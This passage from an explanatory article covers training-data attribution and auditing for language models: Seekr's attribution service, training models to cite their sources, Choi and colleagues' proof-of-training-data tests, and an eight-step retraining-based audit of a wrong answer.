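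The company Seekr offers attribution commercially for models that customers fine-tune on its platform. For each response, the service returns the most influential question-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data, labels their influence high, medium or low, and links them to the source files. According to the documentation, it works only for models trained on the platform after September 22, 2025 that are still running there. The documentation recommends the service for auditing and compliance, but gives no accuracy figures or retraining tests. The service also can't trace responses to pretraining data, so if the base model had already learned that the orchestra was Austrian, the service could not find the source of that mistake.

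### Keeping evidence in advance

A developer can also prepare for such questions during training, for example by training the model to name its sources. According to Liu, Blanton and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues did this in 2024 with documents from the pretraining data. In principle, the developer could attach an identifier to each document and then train the model to give the right identifier along with its answer. The model would have to recall the source from its weights, unlike an assistant that cites web pages it has just retrieved.

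A correct citation shows that the model associates the claim with that document, and a reader can check whether the document supports the claim. The citation doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since other documents may state the same fact. The model also generates the citation, so it can make one up.

Any attribution also depends on having the right list of training documents. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check that list. In a proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough test but would take too much compute, so the auditor relies mainly on three tests that need less.

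The first test uses a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. The developer must derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If someone later substitutes a false dataset, it will produce a different seed and so a different order, which will not match the checkpoints.

The second test, like the provenance test, relies on models fitting recent training text especially well. The auditor samples 1% of the data that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints, and checks that the model fits it better at the second. The test also limits how much of the claimed data the developer can have left out. Suppose the model's fit improves by less than some small amount on 10% of unseen texts. If the developer used all the claimed data, the fit should improve that little on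 hardly any of it. If this happens on 2% of it, at most about 20% (2%/10%) of the claimed data can be missing.

In the third test, the auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints and repeats the training for any suspicious stretches. Excluding this retraining, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original run.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The tests detected invented checkpoints, two training runs joined together, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out. They also detected large secret additions, such as 50% more text between two checkpoints, but they can miss small ones, such as an undeclared page about the orchestra. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't specify the data in advance. The researchers do not claim that it is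 secure against every attack.

Passing these tests is good evidence that the model trained on most of the declared data in the declared order. It doesn't show that the declared data is complete or that any document in it affected a particular answer.

### From an output to a tested claim

An auditor with full access could investigate the "Austria" answer as follows:

1. Rerun the model on the recorded context and check that the answer has the same probability as before, apart from tiny numerical differences.
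2. Remove the retrieved pages, tool results, instructions and earlier messages, separately and together. Continue to the training data only if "Austria" remains about as probable without them.
3. Choose the words to explain and an alternative for comparison, here "Austria" and "Germany", and decide how large a change would count.
4. Check the developer's training record, including every post-training stage.
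5. Search the training data for exact and near matches, and treat each group of near-copies as one candidate.
6. Score the candidates, and other training examples if the budget allows, with the full network, with a subnetwork pruned for this answer and with random masks of the same size.
7. Predict how much the probability of "Austria" will change without the highest-scoring groups.
8. Retrain without those groups and compare the result with the prediction. As controls, retrain without the same amount of random text and without the text that a word search ranks highest. Repeat this with several random seeds.

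Removing 40 near-copies of one web page might lower the probability of "Austria" from 0.20 to 0.03 on average, while removing random pages might leave it unchanged. Repeating the test with the pages selected using the full network and those selected using the random masks would show whether pruning had helped.

The auditor can restart training from the last checkpoint before the model first saw the removed document, provided the optimizer's state is also available, because removing the document can't affect anything earlier. Bergson can set the loss on removed text to zero, which keeps the data order and batches the same. The auditor must then repeat every later training stage. In reinforcement learning, the changed model will generate different answers and so train on different data. This difference is part of the effect of removing the document, but it also makes the result noisier.

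When something is missing, the auditor has to settle for a weaker conclusion or pay more for the same one:

| What is missing | Strongest conclusion available |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Removing a group of examples changes the answer's probability by a measured amount |
| Checkpoints, but retraining is possible | The same, at the cost of retraining from the start |
| Retraining, but checkpoints are available | The examples probably contributed, according to an untested estimate |
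| Both checkpoints and retraining | Further training on the examples would change the answer, which the auditor can test on the finished model |
| The model's weights | The answer matches a training text, or models of a similar design tend to depend on that text |
| The training data | The model can reproduce a text that the auditor supplies, which does not prove that it trained on the text |
| The record of the context | The model gives this answer to a reconstructed prompt, but the original answer may have had another cause |
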